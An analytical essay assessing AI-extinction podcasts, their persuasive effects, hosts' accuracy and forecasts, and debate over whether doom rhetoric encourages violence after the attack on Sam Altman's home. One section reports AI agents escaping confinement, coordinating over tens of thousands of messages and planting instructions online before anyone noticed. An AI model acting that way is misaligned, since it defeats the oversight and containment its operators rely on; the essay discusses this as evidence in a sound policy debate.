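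The Harvard audience heard a host raise objections, while the Munk audience heard two prominent scientists argue the opposing case. That may be why only the Harvard audience moved towards believing in AI doom. If so, Shapira's best episodes, with opponents like Robin Hanson, could be less persuasive than his interviews with people who agree with him, though they would probably leave viewers better informed.

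### What do experiments show?

Melanie Mitchell argued in Toronto that talk of extinction takes attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, then measured how worried participants were about different kinds of harm.

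The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it without making them less worried about present harms. This is much better evidence of cause and effect than the Harvard survey. It suggests that the basic message of these shows can raise concern even in a few words, and that people can worry about extinction and biased software at the same time. Participants were still far more concerned about the immediate risks, which fits what Sherman heard from the Seismic Foundation's marketers.

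Mitchell's objection could still hold in another form. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding about individuals but notes that it leaves open what happens to public agendas, research money and regulators' attention. A voter can add a new worry without giving up an old one, but a congressional committee with limited time has to choose between them. Reading a headline also takes only a few seconds, while an 80-minute podcast takes time that a listener could have spent learning about something else.

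Experts seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and gave them readings on safety. Their concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to count as an effect. One expert complained that a reading simply extrapolated from computing power to reach its conclusion, much as the futurist Ray Kurzweil used to do. The small drop among the Harvard experts also suggests that experts are harder to persuade, though neither result is strong. People who know a field have more objections ready when they hear an argument about it, and some of those objections may be right.

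### Does frightening people make them act?

People can become more worried without doing anything about it. Many studies outside AI, mostly about health, have tested whether frightening messages change what people think and do. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on messages designed to frighten their audience, covering more than 27,000 people. On average, the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received one ended up further in the intended direction than about 61% of the people who didn't. The effect is modest, and the researchers found no general tendency for fear to backfire.

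The effect was larger when the message also told people what to do and assured them that they could do it and that it would help. It was also larger when the message asked for a single act, such as a medical test, rather than a lasting change in habits.

In the 1990s, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who hear a warning first judge whether the danger is serious and likely to affect them. If they think it is, they consider whether they could do anything to reduce it. If they believe they could, they try to deal with the danger. Otherwise they try to deal with their fear, for example by avoiding the subject, deciding that the speaker is exaggerating, or making a joke of it.

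A warning about cancer can direct people to a clinic, but a warning about superintelligence comes with a treaty that two governments would have to sign, and a listener can reasonably doubt that anything he does will affect it. Sherman says that AI may kill your family within ten years, which makes the danger seem as serious as possible, so the warning's effect depends heavily on whether the rest of the episode offers a response that listeners believe in. He may be honest when he says on air that nothing is working fast enough, but Witte's theory predicts that some people will stop listening.

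Brodski worried about this as well. He told Shapira that he had seen people become convinced of doom and then find it harder to live their lives. When Shapira asked whether he would snap his fingers to make 95% of the world's population wake up with a P(doom) of 95%, Brodski said he might not.

The clearest evidence that bleak messages can discourage action comes from a 2024 study of climate change. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action with about 59,000 people in 63 countries. One was to have people read bleak facts about the effects of climate change, chosen to provoke negative emotions. This increased the proportion willing to share information about climate change on social media by about 12%, more than any of the other methods. But participants could also have real trees planted by doing a dull task, which was to search pages of numbers for ones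 that fitted a rule. Those who had read the bleak facts did less of this task than people who had read something unrelated.

Posting a message takes a second, and it may leave people feeling that they have done their part. If gloomy messages about AI have the same effect, they would help most with Shapira's main request, which is that viewers share the show. They could also help a podcast spread quickly while making its audience slightly less willing to do anything difficult. But climate change differs from AI in many ways. Most people had heard gloomy climate news for years before the study, while the argument that AI could cause human extinction may still be new to them.

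The best evidence from AI videos favors asking viewers to do something specific. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* reports that the Siliconversations video that prompted so many emails to politicians had a title promising a "17-Second Trick". This meets one of Witte's conditions, since anyone can spare 17 seconds. Nobody tested the video without the alarming part or without the request, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

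Smith suggested a different approach to Shapira in March. He argued that people act only on dangers a little beyond what they have already seen. The American government would never have monitored fertiliser sales to prevent a bombing before 1995, he said, but it did after Timothy McVeigh's attack. Smith said that if Shapira explained his real fear more clearly, policymakers would do less about it. He therefore advised starting with terrorists who use today's AI agents to make a virus, and bringing up superintelligence only with people who were frightened by that.

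Smith was drawing on his own conversations in Washington, where he said people check that he isn't "with the Yudkowsky people". Shapira replied that some officials there agree with MIRI but won't yet say so publicly. Neither had data to support his claim. Smith's advice would also have a drawback for Shapira even if it worked, because an audience frightened of bioterrorism might be satisfied with better laboratory controls, which would do nothing about an AI that nobody can switch off.

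### How to test the shows themselves

No study of these shows' listeners seems to exist. Fans leave comments and some give money, but people who were bored, unconvinced or too upset to keep listening mostly leave no record. A survey of subscribers would also be skewed, since many of them were worried about AI before they subscribed.

An experiment could avoid this problem by deciding at random who watches. Researchers would recruit adults who had never seen either show, ask for their views, and wait a week so that people were less likely to remember their answers. They would then pay one group to watch a Doom Debates episode with a strong sceptic, another to watch an episode of For Humanity, and a third to watch a podcast of the same length about something else. Half of each of the first two groups would also see an ending that asked them to take one specific action and explained why it might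 help.

Everyone would answer the same questions straight afterwards and again three months later. The questions would have to define doom and give a date, to avoid the confusion over Smith's 10%. The researchers should also ask people to explain the sceptic's best argument, because a debate might teach someone a great deal without changing their P(doom). To measure action, they could let people donate part of their payment to a cause of their choice, or spend ten minutes writing to a politician about any subject. They would also have to count the people who switched off early, because the episode may have put them off.

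If an episode had as much effect as the average frightening message in the 2015 review, a study with about 190 people in each group would usually detect it. An effect a third as large, which seems more realistic after three months, would need about 1,700 in each. A foundation that funds several of these podcasts could easily afford the larger study, which would be expensive for a single podcast.

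Paying people to watch has a drawback, because real viewers choose to watch. A second test could use the adverts that some AI-safety channels already buy. A show could pick a hundred similar towns, advertise an episode in a random half of them, and compare how many emails about AI each town's representatives received over the next month.

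## Do the shows give up accuracy for urgency?

Critics of these shows think the hosts sound far more certain of doom than the evidence allows, presumably because listeners are less likely to act on a warning that sounds uncertain.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic and kept copies of the episodes John Sherman deleted, complains that doomers present a forecast that experts dispute almost as fact. Some of Liron Shapira's statements are good examples. When he released his conference debate of June 2026, he summed up his position by saying that AI "will likely doom us to extinction". But his P(doom) is 50%, and he counts some futures with survivors as doom, so by his own figures extinction is less likely than not. In April he had written in the Doom Debates notes that AI laboratories admit they don't know how to control superintelligence, "which implies we're all about to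 die". He was partly joking, but this too sounds far more certain than his 50% estimate.

Shapira's dates also change with his audience. In February 2026 he told the Frame fellows that superintelligent AI was "coming in the next two years, probably not more than ten years". Four months later, talking to a sceptic, he was happy for "soon" to mean 2050.

One response on Doom Debates was to question Weiss-Blatt's motives. Shapira's episode with Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, included a segment that labelled Weiss-Blatt "Bad Faith". A better reply would be that Shapira gives his number in nearly every episode, admits how rough it is and invites guests who think it absurd, so regular listeners will learn that people dispute the forecast. For Humanity has a much weaker claim to that defence, because only one of 35 recent guests seems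 to have come to argue that extinction is very unlikely.

### Other versions of the charge

The journalist Jacob Ward made his complaint on For Humanity itself in December 2025. He argued that AI only has to be convenient, not sentient, to be dangerous. He expects people to let it choose for them and get worse at choosing, and he thinks Google Maps already shows how this affects the brain. The episode's notes appear alongside The AI Risk Network's *Why Laws, Treaties, and Regulations Won’t Save Us from AI* (2026), and the topics they list include why a focus on extinction alone "alienates the public".

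A show can mislead by leaving things out, even if everything in it is true. But Sherman had already widened his range of subjects by then, and he gave Ward 80 minutes to make his case. The criticism fits the episodes less well than it fits the show's description, which still lists extinction as the podcast's only subject.

In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) asked Kaplan how dangerous AI was. He called the public debate "a real clown show" and the fear that AI will wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, later co-founded several technology companies, and now teaches at Stanford. Lehmann suggested that the fear came from a community in the San Francisco Bay Area and owed more to science fiction than to engineering. Both were talking about doomers in general.

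Kaplan was dismissing a story in which machines come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up. MIRI's argument requires only a very capable system whose goals differ somewhat from those intended. Sherman's short version, in which a vastly cleverer mind sees no reason to leave us in charge, is closer to the uprising story, so Kaplan's criticism applies more strongly to For Humanity.

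Shapira does sometimes talk like a follower. In 2025 he said that reading Yudkowsky's posts as they came out was like sitting in the hall while Beethoven played a new composition. This may explain why he took the argument seriously so early, but it isn't evidence that the argument is right. Kaplan's certainty needs support too, because saying there is nothing to worry about is a stronger claim than putting the risk at 50%.

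The guest who had complained of scammers selling doom, a software developer who calls himself Asian Dad Energy, was talking about the field in general until Shapira asked whether the charge applied to Shapira himself. Money is an unlikely motive, since Shapira takes no pay. Attention is a more plausible one. He told the Frame fellows that he likes it, and he said on another podcast that making the show feels "gamified" because he gets to argue and win subscribers.

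### What do AI's makers admit?

For Humanity's main factual claim is that the people building AI openly admit that it could kill everyone, in as little as two to ten years.

Sherman is right that companies are building something their own leaders have called a threat to the species. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. That July, when OpenAI announced a new alignment team, it wrote that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction".

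The dates are harder to find. OpenAI said in its announcement that superintelligence could arrive "this decade", which at the time meant within six and a half years, but it didn't say when anyone might die as a result. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% for things going "really, really badly" has no date and doesn't mention extinction. The statement they all signed has neither a date nor a probability. Two to ten years is a fair inference if you think superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could kill everyone soon afterwards, but Sherman presents it as something they admitted.

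The phrase "the makers" also suggests that they agree. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he argued in Toronto that the danger wasn't real. By 2026 Altman was saying that the "crazy bad predictions" about AI hadn't come true.

Some of the most striking admissions on the show come second-hand. Stuart Russell attributed the hope for a Chernobyl-scale disaster to a chief executive he didn't name. Andrew Yang's story about self-replicating code came from an unnamed laboratory head. In September 2026 Jim VandeHei of Axios told Sherman that most of the laboratory leaders he had spoken to privately wanted an independent body that could shut down dangerous models. All three may be reporting accurately, but listeners can't check, and views shared only in private aren't open admissions.

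### Is a P(doom) under 10% "kinda crazy"?

That was Shapira's verdict in his talk to the Frame fellows. One of them, Mikey Posada, said he didn't know enough to have his own figure, so he relied on Geoffrey Hinton and on a survey of thousands of AI researchers. He remembered the average as 10 to 20%.

Posada was probably thinking of a late 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which asked 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was about 16%, so he remembered it well, but the median was only 5%. A few high answers can raise a mean well above the median. For example, if five researchers say 1, 2, 5, 10 and 62%, the mean is 16% and the median is 5%.

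Between 38 and 51% of the researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave a figure of 10% or more. The rest, about half or somewhat more, gave a lower figure, which is the view Shapira finds kinda crazy.

Forecasters are more relaxed still. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts argued about threats to humanity and then gave their estimates. These are some of the figures from that tournament, the survey and the people in this story:

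| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% (median) | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% (median) | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (median), about 16% (mean) | Extinction or a similar loss of power |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 10–25% | AI going "really, really badly" |
| Liron Shapira, 2026 | 50% | Loss of nearly all the future's value |
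| John Sherman, September 2026 | About 70% | AI killing him personally |

The rows measure different things, so they shouldn't be averaged, but differences in definition can't explain why the highest value is more than a hundred times the lowest.

Shapira has a decent reply. These surveys are old for such a fast-moving subject, and most respondents had never seen AI agents carry out long tasks. Knowing how to build a neural network also doesn't make someone good at predicting human extinction. And the superforecasters badly underestimated AI in the same tournament, giving it about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasters who were that wrong about AI's abilities may also be wrong about its danger, although being good at maths doesn't make a machine dangerous.

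He can reasonably think that the researchers' figures are too low. Calling them crazy is harder to justify, because his own range starts at 10% and an estimate of 9% would fall just outside it.

For Humanity has made the opposite mistake of understating researchers' estimates of the risk. Its notes to an October 2025 episode with Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wanted to regulate the most advanced AI, cite researchers "estimating up to a 10% chance of extinction", though many researchers had given much higher figures.

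Shapira may not need the 10% figure. His episode with the programmer Casey Muratori has a chapter called "Even 0.1% X-Risk Is Unacceptable" (x-risk is short for existential risk). With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of killing everyone amounts to eight million expected deaths, which most governments would consider worth some effort to prevent. Shapira and Muratori then discussed whether this is Pascal's wager, an argument in which a large enough prize or penalty, however unlikely, justifies almost anything. At one in a thousand it isn't really, since people buy insurance against smaller risks. But a smaller risk justifies a smaller sacrifice, and a worldwide ban that could last for generations is a very big one.

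### The argument with Martin Casado

If nobody can check a forecast of extinction until it is too late, the next best test is the hosts' other predictions. Shapira invites people to check his. On 21 May 2026 he re-released a nearly two-year-old episode under the new title *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*. In the re-release, he asked whose claims had aged better and answered that his had "been aging well".

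Casado, a general partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), explained his views in *AI Safety Regulations*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Shapira then went through the interview in a Doom Debates reaction episode, *Liron Reacts to Martin Casado's AI Claims* (2024).

Casado's argument starts from history. He thinks AI has improved steadily for decades, and that each time it learned something new, people announced that general intelligence was nearly here and then found that it had learned only that one thing. His main example is self-driving cars. Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford won a famous desert race with a driverless car, everyone thought the problem was solved, and twenty years and almost $100 billion later the service still cost more to run than Uber. (Casado put the race in 2003 or 2004 and the distance at 1,200 miles. Thrun's team won in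 2005, over 132 miles. Shapira let this pass.)

Casado explains this pattern by saying the world is "heavy-tailed", meaning that rare cases make up most of its variety. He uses internet searches as an example. Suppose people make 1,000 searches, of which 900 repeat the same 20 questions and the other 100 are all different. The common questions account for 90% of the searches but only 20 of the 120 distinct questions. An AI that has learned the common ones will look very capable, but nearly everything new it meets will be a rare case. Casado thought language models gave roughly the average response to anything, so they would do well on common cases and badly on rare ones. He hadn't seen one that could do the job of a general office worker, though he said "maybe it'll happen".

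Shapira explained heavy tails with billionaires, whose incomes lie far above everyone else's. This is the standard textbook example, but it leaves out some of Casado's point about novelty. Shapira's main answer was that critics could no longer say what AI couldn't do. Ten years earlier, he said, he could have listed drawing a picture on request or chatting in English. By 2024 he could say only that AI could do short stretches of a job but became unreliable when it had to chain several actions.

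Since then, AI agents have learned to chain many actions together, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is far from producing an average response. Shapira was right about what AI would soon be able to do, and Casado was wrong. Casado hasn't quite conceded this. In a later interview, according to a16z, he discussed how AI coding could become a multi-trillion-dollar market and argued that debates about AGI often obscure better questions about how technology creates value.

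But Shapira took few risks in his predictions. He said in 2024 that the last pieces of superhuman AI might come "in two months or two years or 20 years, or maybe even longer", which would fit almost any future. One of his more definite predictions was that working self-driving was probably a couple of years away. This was also fairly safe, because Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in San Francisco with no driver. He also predicted that the billions would easily pay off, which is what Casado, as an investor, was really disputing.

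Shapira also chose which old episode to bring back, and a host with well over a hundred can usually find one that has aged well. The new version runs for 2 hours and 37 minutes, exactly as long as the old one, so to his credit he doesn't seem to have cut the weaker moments. In one of them, Casado describes language models in technical terms as a kind of smoothing, and Shapira compares this to a racist using a coded insult. He says Casado really wanted to call them "stochastic parrots", a well-known phrase for programs that repeat words without understanding them. Shapira does explain why Casado's description was too simple, but the comparison only adds contempt for someone who isn't there to object.

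Casado thought AI wouldn't threaten anyone's existence because it would improve slowly. He was wrong about the pace, which removes his reason for dismissing the threat. But his conclusion, the claim that matters most, could still be true, and it hasn't been tested in the two years since.

### The unemployment forecast

Shapira's clearest prediction failed. In 2023 he heard from friends who had laid people off because AI could do most of their work, especially in chat-based customer service. He extrapolated and predicted that the American unemployment rate would jump from about 4% to at least 6% by mid-2025, but it didn't move.

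Shapira brought this up himself in July 2025, as a guest of Eneasz Brodski and Steven Zuber. He asked himself whether he was going to change his mind and answered "Nope." He said he would "double down" and extend the deadline by two years. He then allowed that it might take three, four or five years, though it felt more like one or two.

This is a strange thing for a Bayesian to say, because Shapira moved the date but kept the theory. Suppose you start out thinking that AI is equally likely to replace workers quickly or slowly. If the quick theory gives an 80% chance of a jump in unemployment by mid-2025 and the slow one gives 10%, the absence of a jump should cut your confidence in the quick theory from 50% to about 18%. The exact numbers don't matter much. If you were willing to make a prediction in public, it must have followed fairly strongly from what you believed, so its failure should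 make you somewhat less confident in that belief.

Shapira may yet be right, since his new deadline is mid-2027. But in 2023 he inferred unemployment across a whole country from layoffs in one kind of job, without accounting for people who lose a job and find another. Economists such as Robin Hanson and Noah Smith expect this sort of adjustment, and Shapira could have learned more from his mistake than that he was early.

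He hasn't dropped the subject. In March 2026 he released an interview about AI agents and employment titled "I'm Watching AI Take Everyone's Job", and in April his livestream had a segment called "$500 Bet on AI Unemployment", though a bet is harder to postpone than a forecast. Yet that summer, on Sherman's weekly news show, he argued that AI would raise average wages, at least until machines can do everything. Both could be true, because wages can rise for people who still have work while others lose their jobs. Still, anyone who read only the interview's title would expect a much gloomier forecast.

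Shapira's prediction of doom is conditional, which makes it harder to prove wrong. When Brodski asked what would lower his P(doom), Shapira said that doom follows once AI becomes better than people at steering events, for example by running a country's space programme. If AI passed that threshold and no disaster began, his theory would start to fail. If AI stalled for ten years, he would move his dates and still expect doom whenever AI reached the threshold. This is logically fair, and we know what would count against him, but we could only test it by building the AI he fears.

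### What did the escaped agents verify?

Roman Yampolskiy told Sherman that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had "experimentally verified" his 2012 paper on confinement, "Leakproofing the Singularity".

According to The AI Risk Network, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and made themselves tools for working together. The activity had already been over for six days when OpenAI flagged it on 19 July. A podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations describes the same events as the escape of two models. The accounts are compatible because a company can run many agents on one model.

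This shows that confinement can fail in practice, at a leading company, with AI well short of superintelligence, and that the people in charge may not notice until the escape is over. Anyone who said in 2012 that such an escape was science fiction should now admit they were wrong.

To test whether better security keeps up with cleverer agents, which Yampolskiy doubts, researchers would need to put agents of different abilities in environments with different degrees of security and measure how often each got out. One escape from one company's test environment isn't enough to answer this, since that environment may simply have had a security flaw. A warning that confinement might fail is also very easy to verify, because any escape confirms it and no number of years without one would refute it.

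He responded to the incident by proposing a ban on general superintelligent agents, but that proposal depends on the much stronger claim that nobody could ever check such a system well enough to trust it. He argues for that claim separately in his work on verification, and the agents' behavior didn't help confirm those arguments. An engineer could conclude from the same events that OpenAI needs better containment and someone to monitor it.

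The events also don't show that the agents wanted to harm people, or wanted anything beyond finishing their tasks. Kaplan thinks AI extinction risk is nonsense, but he takes agents seriously. He compares a chatbot to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and says agents are different. He worries about cybersecurity and about who pays when a product does damage. He could accept everything the investigators found without changing his mind about extinction.

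Yampolskiy was more careful with Yang's rumour about self-replicating code. He doubted that live agents were still hiding online, but said they had most likely left messages that later agents might find. The traces journalists found included an instruction planted in a discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub and an access token that had ended up on a public page.

### How do they handle their mistakes?

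For Humanity's autumn 2026 notes contain many small corrections to its guests, which suggests that the campaign isn't only trying to alarm people. VandeHei guessed that only 2 to 5% of Congress understands AI well enough, and the notes identify this as his own estimate. David Senter, the Texas farmer, described a unanimous resolution against data centres by his farmers' organisation, but the notes' writers say they couldn't find a public copy. They also report that there is no veterinary evidence for viral claims that data centres cause stillbirths in cattle.

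The titles don't get the same treatment. Senter's episode is called "The Volunteer Fire Department's Plan Is To Watch It Burn". The title comes from Senter's account of what a friend, one fire chief near Matador, told him. The article makes that clear, but far more people will see the title than read the article. The two-to-ten-year warning in the show's description has not been fact-checked at all.

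Sherman can also be careless with his own evidence. He told VandeHei that he asked about 40 people at an advertising panel, all daily users of AI, whether they would throw the technology "back in the river", and that nearly all of them raised their hands. This was the day after an Anthropic researcher's resignation had filled the news with warnings. A show of hands in that room, in front of a campaigner, is very weak evidence of public opinion.

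Shapira tends to correct himself in conversation. He conceded a point to Keith Duggar on air, owned up to the unemployment forecast, and advertised a question-and-answer session in early 2026 with the words "Liron Updates His Views!" His livestream of 15 May 2026 has "Liron Caught Rationalizing!?" in its title. To rationalise is to look for reasons to support a conclusion you have already reached. For someone who learned to think from Yudkowsky's blog, as Shapira did, it is one of the worst things to be caught doing. It is to his credit that he put the accusation in the title, though doing so also attracts clicks.

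Neither host seems to keep a public list of predictions with dates, probabilities and results. Keeping one would take little effort and would suit Shapira in particular, because he regards a forecaster's track record as the best defence of estimates like his. A listener who wants to know how often he has been right has to go through hundreds of hours of video.

### Would a calm tone be more accurate?

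The hosts' best defence is that a calm tone can mislead too. If there is a real chance that everyone will die, someone who discusses it in a businesslike tone makes the danger seem smaller than it is, even if each sentence is true.

Shapira doesn't mind the word fearmongering. He told Brodski and Zuber that the world has a shortage of "calibrated fear", meaning fear in proportion to the danger, and that somebody has to supply it. He compared humanity to a patient with an infection and no fever. A fever is unpleasant, but it helps the body fight, and the equivalent would be a public frightened enough to demand aggressive regulation. Brodski said he would like a low-grade fever that people could live with for years.

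Shapira also claims to have standards. He says he wouldn't tell people that "slaughter bots are going to slaughter you", because killer robots with an off switch will probably be fine. On climate change, he said many people believe it will cause human extinction, although that is very unlikely according to the best models. Brodski thought these people were living worse lives because of a false belief, and Shapira didn't defend their fear.

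He accepts that fear has to match the facts, so the defence can't replace the argument about probabilities. Shapira is misleading people if the risk is 0.4%, but a calm presenter is misleading them if it is 50%. His own range of 10 to 90% would justify a good deal of both alarm and doubt, but phrases like "we're all about to die" leave out the doubt.

Shapira's desire for government action on AI may affect his judgment. He was pleased when the American government acted against Fable, an Anthropic model, and the interviewer Nathan Labenz quoted him as wanting "so badly" for the government to be willing to act on AI. People who want something that much tend to be less critical of arguments for it, as investors in AI companies are when they hear arguments against regulation.

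Alarm doesn't have to be inaccurate. A weather forecaster who sees a 50% chance that a hurricane will hit a city can sound worried and tell people to leave, but she would be wrong to announce that it will hit. Shapira usually respects this distinction when somebody asks him for his probability of doom. Most of the inaccuracy is in the titles and slogans, which reach people who will never hear him give that estimate.

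## Does talk of extinction encourage violence?

Critics also say that people who warn of extinction encourage violence. They have said so since Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in Time, and said it much more loudly after an attack in April 2026.

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It landed on a metal gate and started a small fire, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Less than an hour later, a man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. Neither incident injured anyone.

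Federal prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama travelled to California to kill Altman. They say he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and listed the names and addresses of AI executives. HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that they charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs under federal law. San Francisco's district attorney also charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard.

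Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in the state case on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, had already called the case a "property crime, at best", according to PBS's *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home was in midst*. In June, police were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. On 8 July, Ward said Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). A judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August, so no court had yet tested the prosecutors' account.

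Somebody also fired shots at Altman's home within days of the firebomb. A week before the firebomb, there was an armed attack on the home of an Indianapolis politician who supported a local data centre. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) still found no clear trend.

### Is there a link to the shows?

No evidence has emerged that Moreno-Gama followed Doom Debates or For Humanity. The closest connection is PauseAI's public chat server, which he had joined about two years earlier. PauseAI says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he posted 34 messages there, attended no events and had no role in the group. Moderators had once warned him over an ambiguous message. Shapira was sending listeners to the same server, where his show had its own channel, so Moreno-Gama may have seen the show's name, but that doesn't show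 he watched an episode.

He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. According to KRDO, the group told reporters that he stopped posting when the answer was yes.

For Humanity has a firmer connection to an earlier scare, because Sherman had interviewed Sam Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder who disappeared in November 2025. That month, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a report of a threat, and Stop AI warned the big AI companies that Kirchner might be a danger to himself or others. The show gave Kirchner an audience, but he was already a committed campaigner when he went on it, so it wasn't the source of his beliefs.

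According to NonZero Newsletter, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the AI Panic writer, read some of Moreno-Gama's posts and concluded that "AI existential risk" rhetoric had shaped a long process of radicalisation. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that he called AI development "a race to the grave" and wrote that it was "time to actually act". His posts are good evidence of what he believed, but weaker evidence of why he would turn violent, since many people believe the same things and hurt nobody. Even if he was psychotic, the rhetoric may have influenced whom he targeted.

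He could also have come across the idea that AI might end humanity without listening to a podcast. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes that Altman himself once wrote about "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

### How Doom Debates answered

Shapira said on air that there was "no excuse for this act" and no silver lining to it. He invited people on X to come and argue that doomers like him had called for violence. He released a debate with Steven Balik on 16 April and, two days later, one with John Alioto, an AI engineer who has worked with Microsoft and Google. The Alioto debate is the better guide to the dispute, and Shapira published its full transcript in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*

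Alioto began by clearing both Shapira and Yudkowsky of blame, saying that only the attacker is responsible for an attack. He objected to the sentence in the Time essay calling for governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. People work in data centres, he said, and the sentence makes no exception for civilians, allies or countries that never signed the treaty. On his reading, a coalition could bomb Paris because France had declined to join.

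Alioto thought anyone could foresee that some readers would misunderstand such language in a magazine with a huge circulation. It baffled him that doomers could see how today's AI might lead to the end of the world but not how the word "airstrikes" might lead to a firebomb. This is a good criticism, but a similar one applies to Alioto, who accepts that the word could lead to violence but doesn't accept the doomers' account of how AI could end the world.

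Shapira replied that proposing a law isn't calling for violence, even if somebody would have to enforce the law by force. He expects that the major powers would sign a serious treaty, that nobody would then dare to build a forbidden data centre, and that no one would fire a shot. He thinks the airstrike would happen only in the unlikely case that a government ignored every warning. He compared it to a guard shooting someone who is about to plant a bomb in the Hoover Dam. Alioto agreed that shooting the intruder could be justified, but said a policy of doing so was still violent rhetoric, a definition that would also cover support for armed guards anywhere.

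Alioto was right about the essay's wording, and Shapira was defending a milder policy than the one he had read out. Shapira kept describing airstrikes on countries that had broken a treaty, and he partly agreed that it would be lawless for the United States and China to sign one alone and then bomb France or Russia. But Yudkowsky had written about "a country outside the agreement", and he hasn't retreated from this. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he imagines North Korea stealing chips and building a secret data centre. He would have diplomats tell North Korea to shut the site down or see it destroyed with conventional weapons, and he wouldn't let the country's nuclear bombs deter the other powers.

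Alioto said he would not have objected if Yudkowsky had written "sufficient enforcement", even though he would have taken this to include military action. His remaining disagreement with Shapira was therefore about how plainly to mention military action. Shapira feared that vague wording would produce a treaty with a fine of a billion dollars a year, which a country hoping to get rich from superintelligence would happily pay. Yudkowsky also wants plain wording because wars can start when a government misreads a polite threat, and he gives the example of Hitler and Britain's warnings over Poland.

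Alioto suggested saying such things to presidents in private. That might avoid provoking an unstable reader, but voters would then be supporting a treaty without knowing what it could commit them to. Given that cost, plain wording seems better, provided the writer also makes clear who may use force and who may not.

### Why isn't an airstrike the same as a firebomb?

Yudkowsky answers that lawful force should be predictable and avoidable. A government that knows the rules can prevent the destruction of its data centre by switching it off, but a family attacked in their sleep at four in the morning has no rule to follow and gets no warning. Governments would also have to negotiate a treaty in public and answer for using it, whereas a man who attacks a house with petrol decides alone.

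This clearly separates the essay from a call for individuals to attack anyone, though someone could still think the proposal reckless as foreign policy. One commenter on a forum copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* objected that the treaty would authorize force in a way no earlier agreement had, including those against the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Does violence follow from the belief?

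Some critics argue that if a few companies really are about to kill everyone, believers ought to condone attacks on them, whatever Yudkowsky wrote about treaties. The AI Daily Brief summarises an essay in which the author asks what moral framework would let a person facing such a threat only write op-eds. When Shapira raised a similar argument by the writer Sarah Haider, Alioto first called it "absolutely valid", but he rejected it categorically once he understood that it meant condoning the firebomb.

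The argument doesn't establish that a particular act would reduce the danger. A greater danger is more worth reducing, but if the chance of doom is 50% both before and after an attack, the attack has achieved nothing, even with eight billion lives at stake. If the attack makes a treaty less likely, it has increased the danger.

Yudkowsky thinks violence wouldn't prevent extinction. A company that lost its chief executive would appoint another. If one laboratory closed, its researchers would join the others, which would buy the chips it no longer needed. Stopping 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of the people, he writes, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He argues that even a desperate parent whose child has cancer doesn't start killing puppies, because "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer".

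Violence would also discredit the cause. Yudkowsky appeals to statistics on civil movements, and the best-known ones support him. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Those were mostly mass movements against governments or occupying armies, so the figures apply only loosely to a campaign for an AI treaty. The events of April are more direct evidence. Within days, the investor Marc Andreessen was treating the suspect's PauseAI messages as proof of what he had been saying about doomers since 2023, and PauseAI was explaining its moderation records instead of making its case for a treaty.

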